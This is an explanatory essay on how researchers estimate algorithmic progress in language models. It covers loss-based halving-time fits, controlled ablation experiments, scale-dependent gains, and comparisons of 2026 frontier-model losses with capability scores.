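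Ho and colleagues built on that formula to estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. This is the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress.

### The models and the formula

The researchers collected about 410 models, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. The models span more than eight orders of magnitude of training compute. Each had a result on WikiText-103 or WikiText-2, both made up of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The main fit excludes distilled and compressed models and includes at most three models from any one paper, so that a paper with many similar models doesn't get too much weight.

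The starting point is the formula from the Chinchilla study:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

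To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with "effective" quantities that grow over time, where t is the number of years since a reference date:

effective parameters = N × e^(g_N × t)

effective data = D × e^(g_D × t)

If g_D is 0.7, for example, effective data doubles every year, so a model needs half as much text as a model from the year before to get the same benefit.

A simpler formula relating loss directly to total compute and date predicted held-out models poorly and gave implausibly short halving times of one to five months. It predicts the same loss for a sensible model and for a one-parameter model trained on an enormous amount of text if their total compute and date are the same.

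They compared about 90 versions of the formula by repeatedly leaving out one model and predicting its loss. In their preferred version, A and B differ between the three texts, while the exponents and rates of progress are shared. It also sets E to zero, because they couldn't estimate it reliably from the data. The predictions had an R² of about 0.91. The same formula without progress over time had about a third more squared error, which is decent evidence that something besides scale was improving.

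### From growth rates to a halving time

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

halving time in years = ln(2) / (g_N + g_D)

In the published fit, g_N is about −0.01 and g_D about 1.27. Their sum is 1.26, which gives a halving time of 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. The reported median is 6.1 months, which comes from refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data.

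A halving time of m months means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/m) each year. For eight months, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, which researchers usually round to 3× a year.

Ho and colleagues gave somewhat different figures in the first of the study's two versions, from March 2024, than in the final one. The table also converts their intervals into yearly factors.

| Version | Formulas used | Halving time in months | Yearly factor |
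|---|---|---|---|
| First | Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| First | Ten best fits | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 2.9× (1.6–260×) |
| Final | Preferred formula | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) | 3.9× (2.1–12×) |
| Final | A wider range of formulas | 7.5 (1.7–22.5) | 3.0× (1.4–130×) |

The intervals are 95% intervals, except for the final version's preferred formula, where the interval is 90%.

The first version's summary quoted an interval of 5 to 14 months, based only on the preferred formula. The final version's summary gives 2 to 22 months, which also includes the variation between formulas. Epoch AI now reports the result as 3× a year with an interval from 1.5× to 64×, which is the same range in yearly factors. The researchers had also corrected some data and changed how they combined the formulas, but much of the apparent widening comes from including the variation between them. Parker Whitfill,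 a co-author of the time-horizon estimate, later found an error in the study's code, but according to Epoch AI it made little difference to the numbers.

The wide interval matters a lot over long periods. Over nine years, halving every 22 months would reduce the compute needed about 30-fold, while halving every two months would reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁶. Ho and colleagues are skeptical of the fastest rates.

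### How much came from compute?

At the central rate of one halving every 7.5 months, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 compounds to a factor of about 22,000. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×, so the 22,000× figure is an extrapolation.

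The researchers also divided up the improvement in predicted performance between pairs of models using Shapley values. This method adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. They attribute 60–95% of the gains to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to better algorithms. These are some of the comparisons in the final version:

| From | To | More parameters | More data | Better use of data |
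|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Recurrent networks, including an improved type called the LSTM, process text one token at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind most current language models. Better methods account for a smaller share of the gains in the later comparisons, probably because developers were increasing compute so quickly. Ho and colleagues present the percentages only as illustrations because they don't account for uncertainty in the fit.

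The table leaves out better use of parameters because its estimated contribution is almost zero. Taken literally, the fit implies that nearly all algorithmic progress came from needing less data. This is consistent with other evidence that data improvements have mattered more than model design, but the split is unreliable. When the researchers resampled the data, higher estimates for one kind of efficiency tended to come with lower estimates for the other. Epoch AI says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result, while the overall rate of progress was much more stable. The formula also can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of better ways of learning from the same text.

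### The value of the transformer

The researchers estimated the transformer's contribution by multiplying the predicted loss by an extra factor for the 103 transformers in the data, but not for the other 127 models in this fit. Transformers had about 5.4% lower loss for the same parameters, data and date. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, achieving the same reduction through compute alone would take 9.6 times as much, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. The first version's estimate was 7.2 times.

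A gain of 9.6× equals about two years of progress at the average rate. The gain could be larger for long passages, which transformers handle better than recurrent networks do, but the study doesn't control for passage length. The researchers also tried to measure progress without the transformers, but the remaining data were too noisy to give a useful rate.

Ho and colleagues separately calculated the benefit of the Chinchilla study's advice on dividing compute between parameters and data. They first estimated that it was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress, based on a two- to fourfold saving in compute. The final version of their paper reduces the saving to a factor of 1.25 for models the size of GPT-2 and 1.6 for models the size of Google's PaLM.

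### Compute and date rise together

As in the regression in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compute and date rise together, so it's hard to say whether scale or better methods lowered the loss. A simplified version of the fit, with only data and date, shows why this matters:

growth in data efficiency = yearly fall in ln(loss) / β − growth in ln(data)

Suppose ln(loss) falls by 0.10 a year and ln(data) grows by 1. If β is 0.05, data efficiency grows by a factor of e^1, or 2.7, each year. If β is 0.04, it grows by a factor of e^1.5, or 4.5. A slightly weaker estimated effect of data therefore implies much faster algorithmic progress.

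Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a related problem. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In reality some have better methods than others, and this may affect how much data they use. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates the rate of progress. But developers with better methods may need less data to compete, in which case the fit overestimates the rate.

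Whitfill simulated positive and negative correlations between data and the quality of methods, using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. The true growth in data efficiency was set at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

Some evidence suggests that the loss study's estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Experiments that keep the training method fixed put β at about 0.37, while the study puts it at about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that the study could overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. Correcting for this would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years, or a gain of 12% a year. Anson Ho, the study's first author, wrote for Epoch AI that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

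The error is probably less than ninefold, because setting E to zero also makes β smaller. More data reduces only part of the loss, so its percentage effect on the total is smaller than its effect on that part. Better methods have the same limit, so both effects shrink by a similar proportion and their ratio, which determines the rate of progress, hardly changes. The researchers also tried including E and got a halving time of 5.4 months. This was a weak test, however, because the fit put E at about zero for WikiText-103, whereas Gundlach and colleagues use a value of 1.9 in their experiments on web text.

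Simpler comparisons give slower progress than the main fit, but still much faster than 12% a year. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the loss of two earlier ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, and found halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, or 2.0× and 1.7× a year. Each estimate is based on only a handful of models.

A more recent comparison uses tests of reasoning and knowledge instead of loss. Byrnes (2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*) notes that nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that better algorithms and data account for a factor of 40, and cheaper chips and better use of them for the rest. Over seven years, a factor of 40 is also about 1.7× a year. Byrnes thinks the eight-month figure is mostly an artifact of fitting a single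 rate to methods that help more at larger scales, which controlled experiments can test more directly.

### Differences in testing and training

The papers in the dataset didn't all measure loss in the same way. They usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. One year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Switching one older model's vocabulary from whole words to parts of words lowered it by about 30%, roughly as much as three years of progress. Cleaning up the test text and changing how much the tested passages overlap can each shift perplexity by around 10%.

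These differences would add only noise if they were random, but some changed over time. For example, models used increasingly long passages, which make the next token easier to predict. By a rough calculation, the resulting drop in loss may have been 10–60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. Better methods helped make long passages practical, so whether this effect is a source of error depends on the question being asked.

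Ho and colleagues checked several of these problems. Adding a term for vocabulary size gave a halving time of 5.5 months. About 85% of the models had trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text, and fitting only those models gave 5.7 months. Both results are close to the main estimate, so neither problem seems to explain most of the measured progress.

Repeated training data is more worrying, because the study defines D as the size of the training set, and its formula for compute therefore ignores the extra compute used to train on the same text more than once. Some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes. When the researchers counted every token processed, the median halving time fell to 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 22 months. When they gave repeated text less weight, the median was 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how they treated models with an unknown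 number of passes. The eight-month figure therefore depends quite heavily on how the study counts repeated data.

### Models up to 2023

The estimate covers only pretraining, and the newest models in its data are from 2023, so it does not directly apply to reasoning models or to the loss figures OpenAI published in 2026.

The researchers also looked for a change in the rate of progress by splitting the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was large only for 2017. They don't consider this strong evidence of an acceleration, though they had too little data to rule out a modest one. Anyone who uses 3× a year for current models is assuming that the average rate from 2012 to 2023 still holds.

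## Controlled training experiments on old and new methods

The eight-month halving time comes from published models that differed in many ways at once. Researchers who train their own models can change one method while keeping the data and compute the same, so any difference in loss comes from that method. They can also separate the effects of compute and date, because they can train a 2012 design today.

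In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues used controlled training experiments to look for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the loss study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They found less than a tenfold gain in small models. They think most of the rest comes from a few innovations that help much more at large scale.

### Removing one innovation at a time

The researchers started with a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer trained on web text. They swapped one component at a time for an older alternative and retuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

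| Newer method | Older method | Purpose | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer | Normalizing after it | Keeps signals in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW | SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Transforms signals inside each layer | 1.17× |
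| Cosine schedule | Inverse square root schedule | Changes the learning rate during training | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. The researchers built a "Retro" transformer, similar to the original 2017 design, by reverting four components of a modern transformer together. The product of the separate gains was 3.55×, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Components from the same period probably work well together, so an old part reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in its original setting.

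An earlier experiment in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also found a modest combined gain, about 3.5×, from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in a model with 165 million parameters. That figure may be slightly too high, because FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations.

In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other research for three improvements they didn't test: mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×). Including these brought the total to about 60×, still more than 300 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

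### Two lines with different slopes

The researchers next trained LSTMs and transformers at eight sizes each, up to 11 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

Here 1.9 is the assumed loss with unlimited compute, and the exponent a is the slope of the line on a logarithmic plot. In the paper's November 2026 revision, a is 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. A tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss above 1.9 by about 14% for LSTMs and about 19% for transformers.

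That small difference makes the efficiency gain grow with scale. Setting the two losses equal gives the LSTM compute needed to match a transformer:

LSTM compute / transformer compute = constant × (transformer compute)^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The exponent on the right is about 0.39, so the gain grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. If the two slopes were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. Starting from the measured 7.9× at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the formula gives:

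| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over an LSTM | 7.9× | 47× | 280× | 1,700× | 10,000× |

The experiments directly support only the left end of this table. The first version of the paper reported a gain of 6.3× at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at about 3 × 10¹⁶.

Most of the other innovations didn't behave this way. The lines for the modern and Retro transformers were almost parallel, and so were the lines for the Adam and SGD optimizers.

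### From small models to a 20,000-fold gain

The other large improvement that depended on scale came from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended increasing model size much faster than the amount of training text. The Chinchilla study then recommended increasing both at the same rate. Later work traced the 2020 mistake partly to the small models used in the experiments.

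Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this rebalancing instead of training models to measure it. The two recommendations perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the gap between them grows to nearly tenfold around 10²³. The loss study had estimated a saving of at most 1.6× for the two model sizes it considered, so this part of the total is quite uncertain.

The first version of the paper combines the gains at the 2025 compute frontier, close to 10²³ FLOP, as follows:

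- Switching from LSTMs to transformers trained on the 2020 advice gives 846×.
- Rebalancing model size and data gives nearly 10×.
- All the other innovations give about 2.5×, mostly from mixture-of-experts designs.

The product is 21,400×. The first two changes account for 91% of it on a logarithmic scale, the appropriate scale for gains that multiply.

The often-quoted rate of 2.2× a year comes from a separate calculation for 2012 to 2023. By 2023 the paper's compute frontier had reached only 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the total gain was 6,930×. Spread over 11 years, that is 2.2× a year. The revision lowers the total but hardly changes the rate:

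| Result | First version (2025) | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Transformer's gain at a loss of 4.4 | 26× | 29× |
| Total gain, 2012–2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Yearly gain | 2.2× | 2.1× |
| Share from the transformer and rebalancing | 89% | 88% |

The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than the loss study's 22,000×. The first version had a smaller gap and suggested data selection as one possible reason for it. Data selection probably can't explain much, because most models in the loss study had trained on the benchmarks' own training text.

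### Measured progress without new methods

If these results hold at large scale, part of the software progress that researchers have measured comes from growing compute, because new methods don't shift the line equally at every level of compute. In a hypothetical case, developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold by 2025, a study that assumes parallel lines could report efficiency gains of 39% a year, although the methods haven't improved since the switch.

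The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Frontier training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while the gain of the same models over ordinary transformers stays at 2×.

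Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have improved 155× from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400×, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. The switch to transformers alone accounts for almost all of the 155× gain.

In principle, a fit to data from published models could reveal the difference, because developers train models of many sizes in the same year. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with equal compute, the fit should show no progress. But the loss study's formula has no term for a gain that changes with scale, and its data are noisy.

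Scale dependence may also be more common than the experiments suggest. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites one paper that estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20× at 10²⁰. In both papers, the gain increases with compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* found that making a transformer deeper during training also steepens its scaling curve. A 7.4-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute.

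Some methods instead become less useful as compute grows. Forethought mentions a paper which found that filtering training data helps at low compute but hurts when compute is high enough.

### How far can the lines be extended?

Epoch AI finds the argument persuasive but doesn't consider it settled. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so extrapolating the trends to 10²³ FLOP extends them by at least five orders of magnitude. The degree of scale dependence could change over that range.

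Small errors in the slopes matter a great deal over that distance. If better tuning raised the LSTM exponent from 0.067 to 0.073, the gain at 10²³ FLOP in the table above would fall from about 10,000× to about 1,200×. Such an error is quite possible because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Their transformer exponent does agree with the one from another study that used the same tokenizer.

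Some evidence also suggests that the extended lines rise too fast. Josephson's team estimates that the transformer's gain is 20–50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the formula gives 280×. The team ran its own tests only on a small model and relied on a literature review for the transformer, so its estimate isn't a direct check.

The experiments also don't measure gains from better data. Loss can't fairly compare models trained on different datasets, because each dataset prepares a model for different text. Gundlach and colleagues therefore took their 3× figure for better datasets from published comparisons, including one with a claimed 10× gain for its own dataset. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data, four times as large, though their figure covers a later period and is based on benchmark scores instead of loss.

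The experiments also leave out post-training, so they can't explain the gains from reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the year before its February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods need growing compute to produce larger gains, so better data probably explains that period better. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to have scale-dependent improvements too, because a model learns from its successes only if it succeeds often enough, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

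### Measuring progress more often

The effect matters for predictions of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve their own methods faster and faster while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. Forecasters often estimate how likely this is by comparing past growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. If growing compute inflated the past gains, the same research effort would produce smaller gains once compute stopped growing.

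Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the correction is small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with their own recent methods. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×.

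To remove the effect of growing compute, the company would use the 2026 methods to train a model at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the older methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the corrected gain would be 2.5×, which is lower than the uncorrected gain but still substantial.

Frequent comparisons help because the older model already includes the transformer and the rebalancing, so their growing advantage over LSTMs no longer counts as new progress. Only methods adopted since the last measurement can benefit from extra compute, and compute has had little time to grow. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, three months of growth would inflate the gain from even a method as scale-dependent as the transformer by only about 15%.

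Davidson is guessing how companies make these measurements and asks them to publish the data needed to check. The argument also doesn't resolve the problem with the loss study, which fits a single trend across 11 years.

Researchers with fixed compute might also fail to find the best methods. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models that had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. Davidson has argued elsewhere that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale. A laboratory with a large but fixed stock of chips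 might therefore keep finding such gains for some time.

### Which gains count as algorithmic?

Estimates of algorithmic progress also differ because people include different things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes separates five kinds of improvement:

- Changes to the core learning method, such as a new architecture or optimizer, directly reduce the operations needed for training.
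- Methods for handling long passages make models much more useful, but Byrnes doesn't know how to put a number on them.
- Optimizations for particular hardware reduce time and cost, often without changing the number of operations.
- Better data includes expert-written examples, filtering and distillation.
- Some changes give models new abilities, such as reasoning or working with images, and don't fit easily on an efficiency scale.

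Byrnes guesses that the first kind, apart from the transformer itself and the rebalancing, has produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. This guess is far below the usual estimates and is based partly on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

Hardware optimizations are easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the larger system spends more time moving data. If its engineers restore the 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who counts the operations performed will already have included that gain as growth in compute.

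Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that double-counting of this sort contributes to that estimate. Seven years at that rate would give a gain of 16,000×, which Byrnes finds unbelievable for transformers alone. But Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, and thought progress had been slower in 2020. Byrnes has no experience training language models and acknowledges that Amodei knows far more about it.

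One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of innovations, while DeepSeek and other developers had introduced many more, including Muon, an optimizer that the commenter credited with a gain of about 2×. Gundlach replied that the paper was meant to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023, before many of these methods appeared.

Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it. It does count under the broad definition of software progress, as does better data. Byrnes's figure of 30% a year is therefore compatible with a much faster overall rate, as long as data and post-training account for most of the difference.

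## Pretraining loss and capability scores of the same frontier models

The controlled experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the scale of any leading model. Outsiders had almost no loss figures for leading models until November 22, 2026, when Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. On December 4, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss curve and many of the same models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Both were writing about whether laboratories should agree to slow down at set levels of loss, but their figures also show how loss and benchmark scores compare for the same frontier models.

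### The two loss curves

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, explains that OpenAI uses this code because it isn't public, so the models can't have memorized it from the web. The staff joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is the single repository that holds a company's code.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November reached 0.732. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, so a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.761 to about 47%.

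Most of that improvement came in two periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out about four months apart. It then barely changed for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, and that the next sustained improvement began with GPT-5.3.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, working for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the released models' loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain because the second line covers less than a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

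Anthropic's reported losses are much lower than OpenAI's. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model that November. The companies used different test texts, so the lower losses don't show that Anthropic's models predict text better. The unit also affects the number. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.8 per token equals 0.2 per character.

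Percentage changes are somewhat easier to compare. Anthropic's loss fell by about 7% a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then at a rate of about 17% a year up to the November model. By METR's fit, OpenAI's loss fell by 2–3% a year before the break and by almost 20% a year after it. The two companies' recent rates are similar, and OpenAI's acceleration looks more dramatic mainly because its earlier progress was slower. METR made a similar point when it updated its analysis with Anthropic's data.

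### Equal loss, different scores

The loss figures describe base models before post-training, while the AECI scores describe the finished models. These are some of the pairs that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Base-model loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
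| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3, yet o3 scores 12 points higher. The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores differ by more than 10 points. Kaplan concludes that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning raised scores a lot while hardly changing loss.

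The matching losses also support an assumption behind the earlier estimates of how much reasoning training helps. Ho and Berg treated o1 as GPT-4o with reasoning training, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If OpenAI had pretrained a new base model for o1, its loss would be unlikely to match GPT-4o's 0.904 exactly. The loss for o3 is slightly lower, which makes a different base model more plausible.

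Loss is still a useful guide. Anthropic's models from the second half of 2026, along with Claude Fable 5 from June, show a fairly close relationship:

| Model | Base-model loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
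| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

With one exception, models with lower loss have higher scores, but the score gain for a given drop in loss varies widely. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, AECI rose 4.7 points while loss fell by 0.002. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, AECI rose 4.8 points while loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much. Better post-training probably explains much of the first gain.

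Ivanov estimated how much of the improvement in open-weight models comes from outside pretraining. The data covered 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted this formula:

ECI = constant − b × base-model loss + g × release date in years

The coefficient g, the rate at which scores rose among models with equal loss, was estimated at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the rate at equal loss was 52% of the overall rate, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

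Unlike the two companies, Ivanov measured every model on the same texts, all written after the models' training cutoffs, and adjusted for differences in tokenizers. Results were similar for code, web text and a mixture of other material. The estimate is less certain for closed models, whose developers may do much more post-training, and fits to a single laboratory's models sometimes gave quite different results.

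### Turning a fall in loss into compute

A fall in loss isn't yet an estimate of software progress. Someone first has to work out how much compute the older method would have needed to reach the lower loss, and this requires a scaling law. The usual form is:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

As before, E is the loss left with unlimited compute, and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks. Dividing one model's loss above E by another's removes A:

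compute factor = ((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^(1/α)

Neither company has published E or α for its test text, so both parameters have to be assumed. The table shows the compute factor between GPT-4o (loss 0.904) and GPT-6.2 Astra (loss 0.761) for several plausible-looking values of E and α.

| Assumed E | α = 0.15 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 15 | 220 |
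| 0.5 | 18 | 79 | 6,200 |
| 0.6 | 69 | 580 | 330,000 |

For example, with E = 0.5 and α = 0.10, the factor is (0.404 / 0.261)¹⁰, or about 79. The exponent in the middle column is close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers, but they measured loss on web text, and the exponent for OpenAI's code could be different. E has to be below 0.732, since OpenAI has already reached that loss, and Pachocki expects future models to reach 0.68 to 0.70.

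GPT-4.5 provides a rough check on the combinations in the table. OpenAI's usual pattern is a 100-fold increase in compute per full version number, so half a version would be about tenfold. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute and its methods were at least as good, the laws in the first two columns predict a loss of 0.85 or less, but the actual loss was 0.876. Only the bottom right combination in the table, which gives a factor of 330,000, predicts the right loss. This match isn't a good reason to believe that combination, because the tenfold figure is a guess and GPT-4's loss may not be fully comparable with GPT-4.5's.

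The estimate from AECI scores is also very large. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-4o by 49.4 points. If AECI points are about the same size as ECI points, and the Llama slope of 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute still applies, that lead is equivalent to 30,000 to 300,000 times the compute. Most of the loss-based estimates are far smaller, as expected if post-training contributed a lot, but the estimates vary too much to show how much it contributed.

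The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 depends much less on the choice of scaling law. Their difference in loss is equivalent to 1% to 14% more compute under every combination in the table, while their 22-point difference in AECI is equivalent to 100 to 280 times the compute. No reasonable choice of E and α would make these estimates agree, because almost all the improvement happened after pretraining.

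The compute factor also reflects both better methods and larger training runs, so it must be divided by the growth in actual compute to get the compute efficiency gain. If the right factor for GPT-6.2 Astra were 79 and its pretraining used ten times GPT-4o's compute, the gain would be 7.9. If it used 40 times as much, the gain would be about 2. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute for either model.

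### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

The acceleration is surprising under a scaling law of this form. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above E falls by the same percentage each year, so the yearly drop in loss should shrink. For the drop to become seven times larger, effective compute must have grown more than seven times as fast as before, measured in orders of magnitude per year. This holds for any fixed values of E and α.

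If OpenAI's effective pretraining compute had been growing 12-fold a year before 2026, from four times as much compute and three times the efficiency, a sevenfold acceleration would mean growth of 12⁷, or about 36 million times, a year. An increase from 2-fold to 2⁷, or 128-fold, a year is easier to believe, so growth before 2026 was probably unusually slow.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers an explanation for both the slow trend and the break. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then trained progressively larger models with compute it hadn't previously been able to use well. The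 five or six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for another large training run, since outsiders usually estimate the largest runs take three to four months.

gw considers this the default explanation, which others should have to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis. The loss figures fit it quite well. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the rapid fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached in early 2025 with an expensive model it didn't build on. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year. If gw is right, that is a better guide to OpenAI's long-run progress than either of METR's two slopes.

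The account also implies that the fall should slow once the backlog runs out. No clear slowdown had appeared by November 2026. The unreleased model's loss was 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. That gap equals about two months of progress at the faster rate, which is an ordinary lead for an unreleased model.

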